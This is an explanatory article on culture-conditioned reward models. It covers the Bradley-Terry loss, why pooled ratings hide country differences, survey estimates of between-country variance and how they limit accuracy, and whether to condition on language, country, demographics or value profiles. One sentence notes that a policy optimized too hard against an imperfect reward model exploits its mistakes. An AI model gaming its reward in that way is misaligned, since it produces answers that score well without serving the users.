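# Culture-conditioned reward models: predicting preferences that differ by language, country and cultural group

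## What a culture-conditioned reward model is

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. A language model produces too many answers during training for people to grade them all, so developers of AI assistants collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them and use it to grade the rest.

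Most reward models give an answer the same score whoever is asking. A culture-conditioned reward model also takes a label for the user's language, country or cultural group, and its score for an answer can change with the label. If a user asks how to turn down a dinner invitation from a superior, a reply that recommends a plain "no, thank you" might score well under one country's label and badly under another's.

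### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the "policy", by sampling answers from it and scoring each one with the reward model.

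Each preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. Most people find it easier to say which of two poems they like better than to grade either out of a hundred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

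To get from pairs to scores, developers use a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $i$'s part of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A neural network's output can be any number, negative ones included, so it is convenient to write $p$ as $e^{r}$ and call $r$ the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

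$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_j - r_i}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 means about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%. Read backwards, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first answer, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$.

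The reward model itself usually starts life as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head, a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation at the end of the text into a single number. For each preference pair they run the model on both answers, the chosen one $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$, and compute the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

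where $x$ is the prompt. With no gap between the scores the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the average loss over all pairs goes down.

Lambert points out that maximizing the average log-probability differs from maximizing the average probability. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, the logarithmic loss is lowest at the score gap that reproduces 70%. Without the logarithm, the best gap would be infinite, and a 70% majority would look the same as a unanimous one.

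Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction. A score of 3.2 means nothing alone. (InstructGPT's developers fixed the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged 0.)

Some reward models have no reward head. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call these generative reward models and call the type described above classifier-based. Generative reward models are ordinary language models that write out a grade, or a comparison followed by a verdict.

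### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, say 16, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so every new prompt requires the extra computation again.

Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward and changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used PPO and subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because optimizing the policy too far against an imperfect score leads it to exploit the score's mistakes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later method, samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the others. The "group" in the name refers to the sampled answers, not to groups of people.

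*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for social situations in 19 cultures. Before GRPO starts, it rescales the raw scores by subtracting the median, dividing by a measure of spread and applying the logistic function, so that a few extreme scores cannot dominate the training.

Both uses compare answers to the same prompt. If the gap between two answers' scores is wrong, the policy will produce the wrong answer more often. Averaging across raters starts to do harm when it distorts this gap.

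### Two countries and one score

Suppose equal numbers of raters from countries A and B compare two answers to a prompt. The answers differ only in tone, one formal and one informal. The formal answer is preferred by 70% of raters in A and 30% in B.

A global reward model trains on the pooled ratings without country labels, and exactly half of those raters chose the formal answer. The best reward gap it can learn between the two answers is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, even though each country had a clear majority for one of them. Best-of-N will then choose between the answers on some other feature or on rounding error, and reinforcement learning will push the policy towards neither tone.

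Fit the two countries separately and the gaps come out as

$$\text{A: } \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = +0.85 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} = -0.85$$

with the formal answer ahead in A and behind in B. The global model predicts a given rater's choice no better than a coin. A model with the country label gets 70% right, which is also the most that any model can get right here if it knows nothing about the rater except the country. The average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

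If A supplies three raters for every one from B, instead of equal numbers, the pooled share for the formal answer rises to 60% and the pooled gap to +0.41. Best-of-N then returns the formal answer to everyone, including B's users, only because the developer hired more raters from A. Real training data can be far more lopsided than three to one. InstructGPT's was over 96% English.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the ratings but that the reward model is not given. In the pooled model, the rater's country is hidden context, as are age, income and anything else about the rater that the data set leaves out. The paper also proves which voting rule the pooled score is equivalent to.

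### Adding the label

Conditioning takes one piece of the hidden context and makes it an input. The score $r(x, y)$ becomes $r(x, y, c)$, where $c$ is the conditioning label, and the probability that someone with label $c$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, c) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1, c) - r(x, y_2, c)\big)$$

The loss keeps its form. Each preference pair simply has to carry the label of the rater who made the choice.

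In the simplest case, $c$ is the name of a country, the language of the prompt, or both (a locale). In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), $c$ can be any text that narrows down what the user meant. For example, the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives. *CUMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes a demographic profile (country Thailand, religion Buddhism, age 55) as a sentence and converts it into a vector for the model. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), $c$ describes the user's values, their style preferences, or both. The context $c$ can also represent a single person, as in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which assumes a separate reward function for each type of person and has the model infer the right one from a few comparisons that person made.

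A label helps only where preferences differ by label. Sun and colleagues separate consensus tasks, where the best answer is the same for all users, from non-consensus tasks, where it varies. They count mathematics, code and compliance with safety rules as consensus tasks. The classification is hard to dispute for mathematics, but not for safety. Zhang and colleagues list safety among four domains in which a reward model needs cultural awareness, since their safety prompts deal with toxic language, and what offends people depends on where they are.

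A wrong label does more damage than none. Pitis and colleagues show that a conditioned model's error on a pair of answers can be no larger than the sum of two parts:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| \;+\; |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true score gap, a hat marks the model's estimate, $c$ is the true context and $\hat c$ is the context the system assumed. The first part is the model's error when it has the right label, and the second is how much the wrong label changes its prediction. In the two-country example, if the system labels a user from B as being from A, a perfect conditioned model predicts +0.85 when the true gap is −0.85, an error of 1.7. The global model predicts a gap of 0, so its error is half as large.

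Scores under different labels are also not on the same scale, because adding a constant that depends only on $c$ to them does not change the formula's result. If the formal answer scores 2 under A's label and 1 under B's, we cannot tell from these scores which country's users would be happier with it.

### Liking an answer and fitting a norm

Researchers pursue two different goals under the heading of cultural reward modelling, and the word "preference" hides the difference.

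One goal of a culture-conditioned reward model is to predict what raters in a place prefer. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak et al., 2026) trains a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand, on choices people there made between chatbot answers. The paper tests each model mainly on how often it predicts the choices of other raters from the same country. A pair of answers counts for less in training when the rater's choice strongly contradicts a global reward model, because the choice may reflect an inconsistent rater rather than a cultural difference.

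The other goal is to judge whether an answer fits the norms of a place. Yuan and colleagues start with 1,636 written norms and have AI agents turn them into social scenes where a norm applies but isn't stated. Several language models then propose what to do, and an AI evaluator grades the proposals for cultural appropriateness. Each pair of proposals with different grades becomes a preference pair. The loss is the same Bradley-Terry loss as above, but the preferred answer is the one the evaluator graded higher, and no one from the culture has stated a preference. Zhang and colleagues test reward models in a related way. They have language models answer a question using the matching cultural reference to get the right answer, and using a mismatched reference to get the wrong ones.

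People often like things that a norm discourages. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) builds test scenes from such conflicts. In one, a guest feels uncomfortable about taking off their shoes in a home where the host expects it. In another, a diner in the United States, where the norm is a tip of 15 to 20%, would rather round the bill to the nearest dollar. Each scene offers two actions, following the norm or allowing the preference, and the paper treats neither as correct.

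So a model can predict a group's choices well and still misjudge its cultural norms, or the reverse. For example, a model may predict American raters' choices very well because it has learned that they like short answers with a friendly opening, yet still rank bad advice on tipping above good advice. Another model may have learned the tipping norm and many others but fail to predict whether the same raters want a list or a paragraph. Test data for one goal will not expose a failure at the other.

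The label $c$ also differs in meaning: it describes the reader of the answer when the goal is to predict preferences, and the place where the action happens when the goal is to judge appropriateness. In one scene written by Borah and colleagues, a diner from Niger eats in an American restaurant. The norm model needs the label "United States" and the preference model needs "Niger", but a system with a single country field can hold only one of them. For these reasons, the description of each system in the sections below includes the goal it serves.

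### One average, one score per group, or a distribution per group

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF, as developers practise it, fits the average human preference and treats the variation around it as noise. They define three ways a model could do better. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one (the name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable). A steerably pluralistic model answers in keeping with a given attribute, such as a culture or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would.

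In the example of the two countries, an Overton-pluralistic assistant would offer both versions of the letter. A steerable one would write formally for A and informally for B. A distributional one would write formally for A in seven out of ten conversations and informally in the other three. Most work on culture falls under steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes alignment to particular cultures as a popular use of steering, and Oh and colleagues also describe their country models in terms of steering.

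A designer can have a reward model predict one average for everybody, one score per group, or a distribution per group. The average needs the least data, since every rating trains the same model, and it is right wherever the groups agree. A score per group recovers the +0.85 and the −0.85, but each score is estimated from fewer ratings.

The third option becomes useful when there are more than two answers. With two, a gap of +0.85 already implies that 70% of A's raters prefer the formal one. If we add an answer with a neutral tone, and 70% of A's raters want as much formality as possible while the other 30% want as little as possible, then 70% prefer formal to neutral and 70% prefer neutral to informal. On a single scale the two gaps add up to 1.7, which implies that 84% prefer formal to informal. The true figure is still 70%, because the same 30% disagree each time. A single score per group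 can only represent one noisy preference shared by all of A's raters, so representing both camps requires a model of the distribution. This matters in practice because people in the same country differ so much from one another.

The policy does not have to copy the distribution of preferences. If the assistant cannot tell which style a user from A prefers, always writing formally pleases 70% of these users, while writing formally at random 70% of the time pleases 58% ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$). The distribution is still useful because the developer can see from it that 30% of these users would rather have the other version, so the assistant can ask or offer both.

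## Estimating how much country can predict

Before building a reward model conditioned on country, a developer can estimate how much of the disagreement in ratings a country label could explain. If most of the disagreement is between people from the same country, the label cannot help much, however well the model uses it. Since the 1980s, psychologists and management researchers have measured how much values and attitudes vary within and between countries. Their figures are only a first guess for reward models, because the studies did not ask about chatbot answers.

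### Splitting the variation

Take something that differs from person to person, such as how strongly someone leans towards a formal answer over an informal one. The lean of person $i$ in country $c$ has three parts:

$$d_{ic} = m + b_c + w_{ic}$$

Here $m$ is the average lean over all countries, $b_c$ is how far country $c$'s average departs from $m$, and $w_{ic}$ is how far the person departs from their country's average. Write $s_{\text{between}}$ for the standard deviation of the $b$'s and $s_{\text{within}}$ for that of the $w$'s. The between-country share is

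$$\rho = \frac{s_{\text{between}}^2}{s_{\text{between}}^2 + s_{\text{within}}^2}$$

At a share of 0 every country has the same average. At a share of 1 all compatriots are identical.

In the previous section's example, 70% of country A's raters and 30% of country B's preferred the formal answer. If a formal choice counts as 1 and an informal one as 0, the country averages are 0.7 and 0.3. Each is 0.2 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between countries is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The variance within each country is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Country therefore accounts for $0.04/0.25$, or 16%, of the total variance, and the other 84% is within countries, even though the two majorities prefer opposite answers.

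With real ratings, taking the variance of the country averages directly gives too high a figure. An average over $k$ raters carries a chance error with variance $s_{\text{within}}^2/k$, so the averages would differ a little even if the countries were identical. Analysis of variance removes this error. It computes $MS_B$, which is $k$ times the variance of the country averages, and $MS_W$, the average variance inside countries, and combines them:

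$$\hat\rho = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

Statisticians call the result the intraclass correlation, because it is also the correlation between two people drawn at random from the same country.

### What the surveys found

Much of the older evidence uses four dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede proposed in 1980: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (putting competition and success ahead of care and quality of life) and uncertainty avoidance (unease in unclear situations). *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that had measured these dimensions or close equivalents in 32 countries and regions. It found that 16 to 21% of the variance lay between countries and the rest lay within them.

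Each data point in the analysis is the average of a whole sample, though people often quote these figures as if they described individuals. Averaging removes most of the differences between the people in a sample, so using individual answers would have shown more variation within countries and lowered country's share of the variation. The analysis also has a bias that lowers the share. Two studies in the same country can differ because of their methods, and the analysis counts that difference as variation within the country. Taras and colleagues reduced this second problem by standardizing the scores separately for each questionnaire, and they say that only a new data set of individuals could settle the matter.

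Estimates from individual answers are lower. According to Taras and colleagues, Hofstede attributed 4.2% of the variance in his survey responses to country, and Gerhart and Fang's 2005 re-analysis of his data found 1 to 7%. An earlier meta-analysis by Steel and Taras gave 10 to 30%. A single answer to one question contains much random error, which counts as variation within countries, so the lowest of these figures probably understate how much people's settled values differ by country.

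Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three data sets that measure values in different ways: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They found more consensus than disagreement on which values matter most. People across countries rated autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture as something a society shares.

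In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) computed the between-country share of variance for each of 243 variables in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 87,882 people in 59 countries. Twenty judges sorted the questions into topics. The average share was 31% for questions on sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% for both corruption and migration, 13% for the economy, and 9% for science and technology. The share never exceeded 50%.

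The share of variation that country explains depends on the topic. A reward model that handles questions about dating or prayer has about three times as much country variation to learn from as one that handles questions about technology. Saucier and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, found a similar ordering among 8,883 people, mostly students, in 33 countries. The largest differences concerned religion, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnonationalism. Differences were smaller in the values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study.

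The two studies seem to disagree about family because they asked about different things. In the World Values Survey, people nearly everywhere say that family is important, and the share for that question is very low. Who lives with whom, and who does what at home, varies much more. The same distinction would apply to a reward model. Almost any rater will prefer an answer that takes family seriously, but raters may split by country over whether a grown son should move out.

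These shares also depend on which countries are in the data. Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought the total to 88 countries and gave Europe more weight. The new pattern of shares correlated with the old one at only 0.60. A developer who serves six European countries therefore cannot rely on a figure from a worldwide survey.

### From a share to a limit on accuracy

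Suppose a reward model has the exact average preference of every country but no other information about the user. Its best prediction is that each person prefers whatever their country leans towards. This section estimates how often that prediction is right.

Start with a pair of answers for which the world as a whole has no lean, so $m = 0$, and assume that country effects and personal departures both follow a normal distribution. Divide each by its standard deviation to get $u = b/s_{\text{between}}$ and $v = w/s_{\text{within}}$. Plotted on a plane, the point $(u, v)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The guess fails when the country leans towards the formal answer ($u > 0$) but the person's own departure outweighs it, which happens when

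$$v < -\frac{s_{\text{between}}}{s_{\text{within}}}\,u$$

Those points fill a wedge with an angle of $\pi/2 - \arctan(s_{\text{between}}/s_{\text{within}})$. A second wedge of the same size holds the people who lean formal in an informal country. Together they take up a fraction $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1\pi\arctan(s_{\text{between}}/s_{\text{within}})$ of the full circle, so the guess is right with probability

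$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{between}}}{s_{\text{within}}}\right)$$

If 10% of the variation lies between countries, the ratio of the two standard deviations is one third and the guess is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% without the country label. If 20% lies between countries, the ratio is one half and the guess is right 65% of the time. With the average shares from the World Values Survey, the formula gives an accuracy of about 60% for science and technology, 67% for religion and 69% for sexuality. To reach 75%, half of all the variation would have to lie between countries.

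The model in the two-country example did better than this, getting 70% right, because the majority was equally clear in both countries. When country effects follow a normal distribution, many countries are close to the middle, and knowing that a user comes from one of them barely helps predict their preferences.

Now suppose that people worldwide do, on average, prefer one answer to the other. For example, most people everywhere prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and a polite refusal to a rude one. The table gives the accuracy for different shares when the average preference for one answer is 0, 0.5 or 1 standard deviation of the total variation, under the same normal assumptions.

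| Shared lean | No label | Label, share 0.1 | Label, share 0.2 | Label, share 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 60.2% | 64.8% | 68.5% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 69.1% | 69.8% | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| 1 standard deviation | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.3% | 84.8% |

With a shared lean of one standard deviation, the country label adds less than a percentage point of accuracy, even at a share of 0.3. Countries still differ as much as before, but this rarely changes which answer is ahead. At a share of 0.2, about one country in eighty leans the other way. For the rest, the label only changes the model's confidence in a guess it would have made anyway.

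Conditioning therefore improves these guesses only where it reverses the order of two answers. Best-of-N depends only on that order, so a label that moves the predicted majority from 80% to 90% doesn't change the chosen answer. The label does lower the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer who looks only at the loss can see an improvement even though users get the same answers.

Fischer and Schwartz found that nearly everyone rates some values as important. On questions that depend on these values, a global reward model will already choose well for most countries. Before paying for ratings from twenty countries, a developer could check how many preference pairs in a small pilot have opposite majorities in different countries. That number is more informative than the share of variance alone that country explains.

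The limit assumes that the model knows the country averages perfectly. A real model has to estimate them from ratings, and with few ratings it will sometimes wrongly reverse a ranking. The limit does not apply to a model that also has information about the individual, such as their earlier messages.

### Why a small share can still matter

These numbers make country conditioning look hardly worth the trouble, and for many prompts it probably isn't. There are three good replies.

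The average understates how much country labels could help on the topics they are mainly meant for, such as religion, sex and family roles, where shares are highest. Palikot and colleagues note that earlier studies put the share for religiosity anywhere from about 25% to about 40%, and at 40% the accuracy limit rises to 72%. A badly judged answer on these topics can also cause serious offence, which accuracy doesn't reflect because it counts every error equally.

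Small gains also add up. Across 100 unrelated pairs of answers, each with no shared lean and a share of 0.1, the user gets the answer they prefer about 50 times from a global model and about 60 times from a conditioned one. That difference is noticeable over months of use, although the user could not identify any single answer that the label had fixed.

Many small differences together also make a country's overall profile distinctive. When country's share of the variance is 0.1, the averages of two randomly chosen countries lie about 0.38 within-country standard deviations apart, and their populations overlap by about 85%. We could tell which of the two countries a person comes from 57% of the time using their answer to one question, 83% of the time using 25 unrelated questions, and 97% of the time using 100. Accuracy would rise more slowly with real survey answers, because they are correlated.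 This helps explain how people can find cultures unmistakably different while researchers keep finding that people from the same country disagree on almost everything.

Even knowing for certain that someone is from country A gives only 60% accuracy in predicting their answer to the next question. Sun and colleagues' CUMA, which gives cultural groups their own parts of the model, assumes that the groups' preferences differ widely. That may be true of a whole profile, but it isn't true of a typical single question, where the groups' preferences overlap by 85%.

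The last reply is that predicting a population is a different task from predicting a person. If the share is 0.1, about 63% of people prefer the formal answer in a country one standard deviation above the average country, compared with 37% in a country one standard deviation below. The country label is a poor guide to any one user in either place, but a developer can use it to estimate the mix of preferences that a policy serving millions of people has to suit.

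Group averages are also much easier to measure than the share suggests. If we average the answers of $k$ people in each country, the part of the variation in those averages that reflects real differences between countries is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If country explains 10% of the variance, averages from 100 raters per country have a reliability of 92%. Even at Hofstede's 4.2%, the reliability is 81%. National averages can therefore be quite reliable and still be nearly useless for predicting what an individual user wants. Taras and colleagues report that Hofstede defended his indices on similar grounds, insisting that his model applies only to comparisons between nations.

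### When people judge their own country

Surveys of values don't closely resemble the requests for advice that people make to a chatbot. An experiment by Borah and colleagues (June 2026) comes closer. Their benchmark, PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off), consists of scenes in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. They drew the norms from two existing collections that together cover more than a hundred countries, and had GPT-4o write a plausible conflicting preference for each norm.

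The participants were 200 people recruited online in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each read seven scenes, set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one. For each scene, they said what they would do themselves and what people would consider socially appropriate, choosing both times between following the norm and allowing the preference.

The strongest predictor of norm-following was the country where the scene took place, followed by the participant's own country and then the distance between the two countries. Age and gender had small effects that were not statistically significant. This ordering supports labeling where the action takes place, which a model of norms needs, more than labeling the reader's country. But the ordering could also arise because scenes in different countries involve different norms, and some norms are harder to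 break than others.

Participants' own choices differed modestly from their views of what is appropriate, and the direction depended on the country. In Brazil and India, people allowed preferences more often in their own choices than they thought society would. In the United States and South Africa, they did so less often. If a data set covers only people's own choices or only their views of what is appropriate, users who assume it measures the other will misread these patterns.

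Borah and colleagues found that participants agreed least about scenes set in their own country, which is the result that bears most directly on the between-country share. They measured agreement for each scene and demographic group as the fraction of participants who chose the more common option, so a 70–30 split counts as 0.70. To explain the result, they draw on earlier psychology, which holds that people see more variety in their own group than in others and judge unfamiliar cultures by simpler schemas.

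If that is right, outsiders will agree with each other about how things are done in India more than Indians do, so the Indians' ratings will look noisier. A developer who filters for high agreement would then keep the outsiders' simplified picture and discard the ratings of people who know the country.

The finding needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it. Two hundred people each read seven of the 63 scenes, so each scene had about 22 readers on average, before any split by country or demographic group. The measure exaggerates agreement in small groups. When people choose at random, a group of two scores 0.75 on average and a group of twenty scores about 0.59. If the groups judging their own country were larger than the others, their agreement would be lower for that reason alone. The number of judgments is also puzzling. Borah and colleagues report 4,098 valid ones, but 200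 people answering two questions on seven scenes would produce 2,800.

They also gave the same scenes to language models. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models allowed personal preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and followed the norm more often in East Asian, South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. These shifts are not evidence that people in those countries differ by as much, and Borah and colleagues warn that the pattern may come from stereotypes in the training data.

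Giving a model the participant's country and demographic group did not reliably bring its answers closer to the human ones. The average error in predicting how often people allow the preference fell from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo and from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen, but it rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek, which had been the most accurate of the three without this information. The models were even worse at predicting which scenes people disagree about. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, reached a correlation of only 0.24 between the variation in its own answers and the disagreement among people.

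## Choosing what to condition on: language, country, values or the individual

Most cultural data sets record the rater's country, but a reward model could also condition on the language of the prompt, a group inside a country, a religion, a statement of the user's values, or a representation of the individual learned from their ratings. Finer labels carry more information, since identifying a person also identifies their country, but each has fewer ratings to learn from. A label that would give the best predictions with unlimited data can therefore do worse than a coarser one with the data a developer has.

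### Prompt language

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) explains that language remains the usual proxy for culture in multilingual research because every prompt already has one. The paper also shows that this proxy hides differences in clinical norms and health beliefs among people who share a language. A medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. A reward model given only the label "Spanish" would average preferences from Chile and Mexico, just as a global reward model averages over all countries. The problem can be worse in English. PRISM, a 2024 data set of preference ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, is mostly in English, so a language label would separate almost none of its raters.

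Even for Danish and Dutch, which are each spoken mostly in one country, prompting a model in the language does not reliably elicit that country's values. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked six language models, in four languages, to imagine surveying ten people on a topic and write down the answers. They compared the share in favour with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models matched American values better than Dutch ones. Three did so in Danish, all six in English and none in Portuguese.

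Models with greater skill in a language did not reliably agree more with local values. Google's Gemma models did agree more as their language skills improved, in all four languages, but OpenAI's models agreed less with Dutch values as their Dutch got better. These models date from 2024 or earlier. *MSQA* (2026), a test of 21 leading models on cultural facts in 11 language groups, also found that models can have large gaps in cultural knowledge despite strong multilingual performance.

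These experiments measured language models' writing rather than raters' preferences. They matter for reward models because a language label also brings in whatever the underlying language model already associates with that language. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), prompt language moved models' answers towards those of people of the matching nationality, but the answers stayed closer to those of American participants.

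The same user may also write prompts in different languages. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness to Arab users. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.92 on Arabic prompts, but 3.26 on the same prompts in English and 3.07 in Chinese. An Arab user who switches to English for a work question therefore gets answers that fit less well.

Specifying a country as well as a language does not always restore the missing detail either. When *The Alignment Veto* (2025) named 14 Arabic-speaking countries in turn, models gave the same answer for all of them on 46.5% of questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic, so the country label had less effect in the local language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) repeated its task in local languages for 16 societies, and every model still estimated less variation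 between societies than the survey had measured.

### Country

Asking for a user's country takes one question at sign-up. As the previous section showed, country can predict a population's average well but an individual's choice badly. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) found the same pattern in language models.

Wang had two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, simulate 685 European Social Survey respondents from each of 30 countries answering 42 questions. When Qwen had only the respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding politics, education, income, household and region brought no consistent gain, and accuracy in predicting individuals' answers stayed negligible throughout. Wang concludes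 that the country's name triggers a fixed assumption about the country, which details about the person don't change.

Averaging neighbouring countries' survey results, without a language model, estimated a country's levels more accurately than any of Wang's model conditions did. A developer who lacks ratings from Slovenia would probably do better to use its neighbours' ratings than to rely on what the model associates with the word "Slovenia".

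Migrants' country of birth differs from their country of residence. Wang's fuller profiles included birth country and citizenship, but a few migrants have little effect on a national average, so the lack of a gain doesn't show whether country of birth or country of residence better predicts a migrant's own preferences.

For some choices, neither language nor country matters. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) asked people to choose between an AI answer and a version rewritten to reduce its risks. They preferred the rewritten version 66.8% of the time, and neither location nor language had a statistically significant effect on the overall preference. When groups share a strong preference like this, a country label rarely reverses the order of two answers.

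### Groups inside a country, and religion

Age, gender, education and ethnicity predict individual judgments poorly. They are the obvious fields to add when country is too coarse, and data sets often include them already.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten data sets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Their regression separated the effect of the text from the effect of the rater's background. Background explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings, whereas background and attitudes together explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. In the two data sets with volunteers from 87 countries, background explained 0.5% and 1.7%, but these data sets recorded only basic facts about each person.

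Hu and Collier also included people's backgrounds in prompts to models of that period, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Accuracy improved modestly on some measures and not at all on others. When background explained less than 10% of the variance in people's answers, the models' predictions often explained close to none of it.

One possible explanation is that nobody had trained those models to use the information. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, with the kind of prediction head that reward models use, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, all in the United States. The model received the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an ID number for the rater.

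For raters seen in training, demographics improved predictions on new texts, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. For raters not seen in training, demographics gave practically no gain over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues then found that, among the raters seen in training, demographics helped for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data and hardly at all for people who shared a common combination. The model had been using the attributes to identify individual raters.

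The same mistake can happen with a cultural data set. If it contains only one 60-year-old Chilean woman with a doctorate, a model given all four facts can memorize her taste, and testing it on her remaining ratings will make the gain look like an effect of culture. The test therefore has to use people who are not in the training data.

Results are similar for chatbot answers in PRISM. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a language model predicting a rater's choices from their demographics was right 53 to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With the rater's past choices it reached 56 to 57%, while a fine-tuned reward model reached about 63%.

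Religion deserves separate treatment because attitudes to it vary so much between countries, though for the same reason a country label already contains part of the information. Religious affiliation is awkward to collect, since many people won't tell a chatbot company their faith. It is also a poor guide to observance, because a lapsed Catholic in Brazil and a daily churchgoer in Poland get the same label. How religious someone is may be more useful. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), religiosity was the best single demographic grouping found for predicting one large set of hate-speech ratings, although grouping people by their values predicted better.

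### Statements of values

A value profile is a short text describing a person's values, such as a high tolerance for offensive language or a strong belief in individual liberty. Sorensen and colleagues had a language model write the profile from some of a person's past ratings, then trained a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the person's other ratings from the profile.

To compare profiles with other descriptions $g$ of a rater, they measured how much each one lowers the average loss on raters who were not in the training set:

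$$I(g) = \text{loss with no information about the rater} \;-\; \text{loss with } g$$

On the four largest data sets, the raw past ratings reduced the loss most. Profiles achieved over 70% of that reduction. Demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant reduction, except on American political opinions, where party affiliation accounted for most of the improvement. Giving the model both a profile and demographics usually worked best.

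Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into a few clusters, each with one shared profile. On a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, grouping people into two clusters gave better predictions than grouping them by country. The clusters differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxic language, and with four clusters, each had a similar mix of all the demographic groups. On political opinions, where a demographic division did matter, the clusters were largely liberals and conservatives, even though the method had no access to anyone's politics. The experiment used only about 8,000 of PRISM's ratings, so the results there were too noisy to rank the ways of describing raters with confidence.

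Building a profile of a user's values takes either several of their ratings or a few sentences they write. Users can read and correct a profile, which they can't do with a vector of weights. But a profile inferred from ratings is a guess, since different values can produce the same ratings, and some people won't want a company inferring their values. Sorensen and colleagues tested only English profiles.

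### An identity learned from ratings
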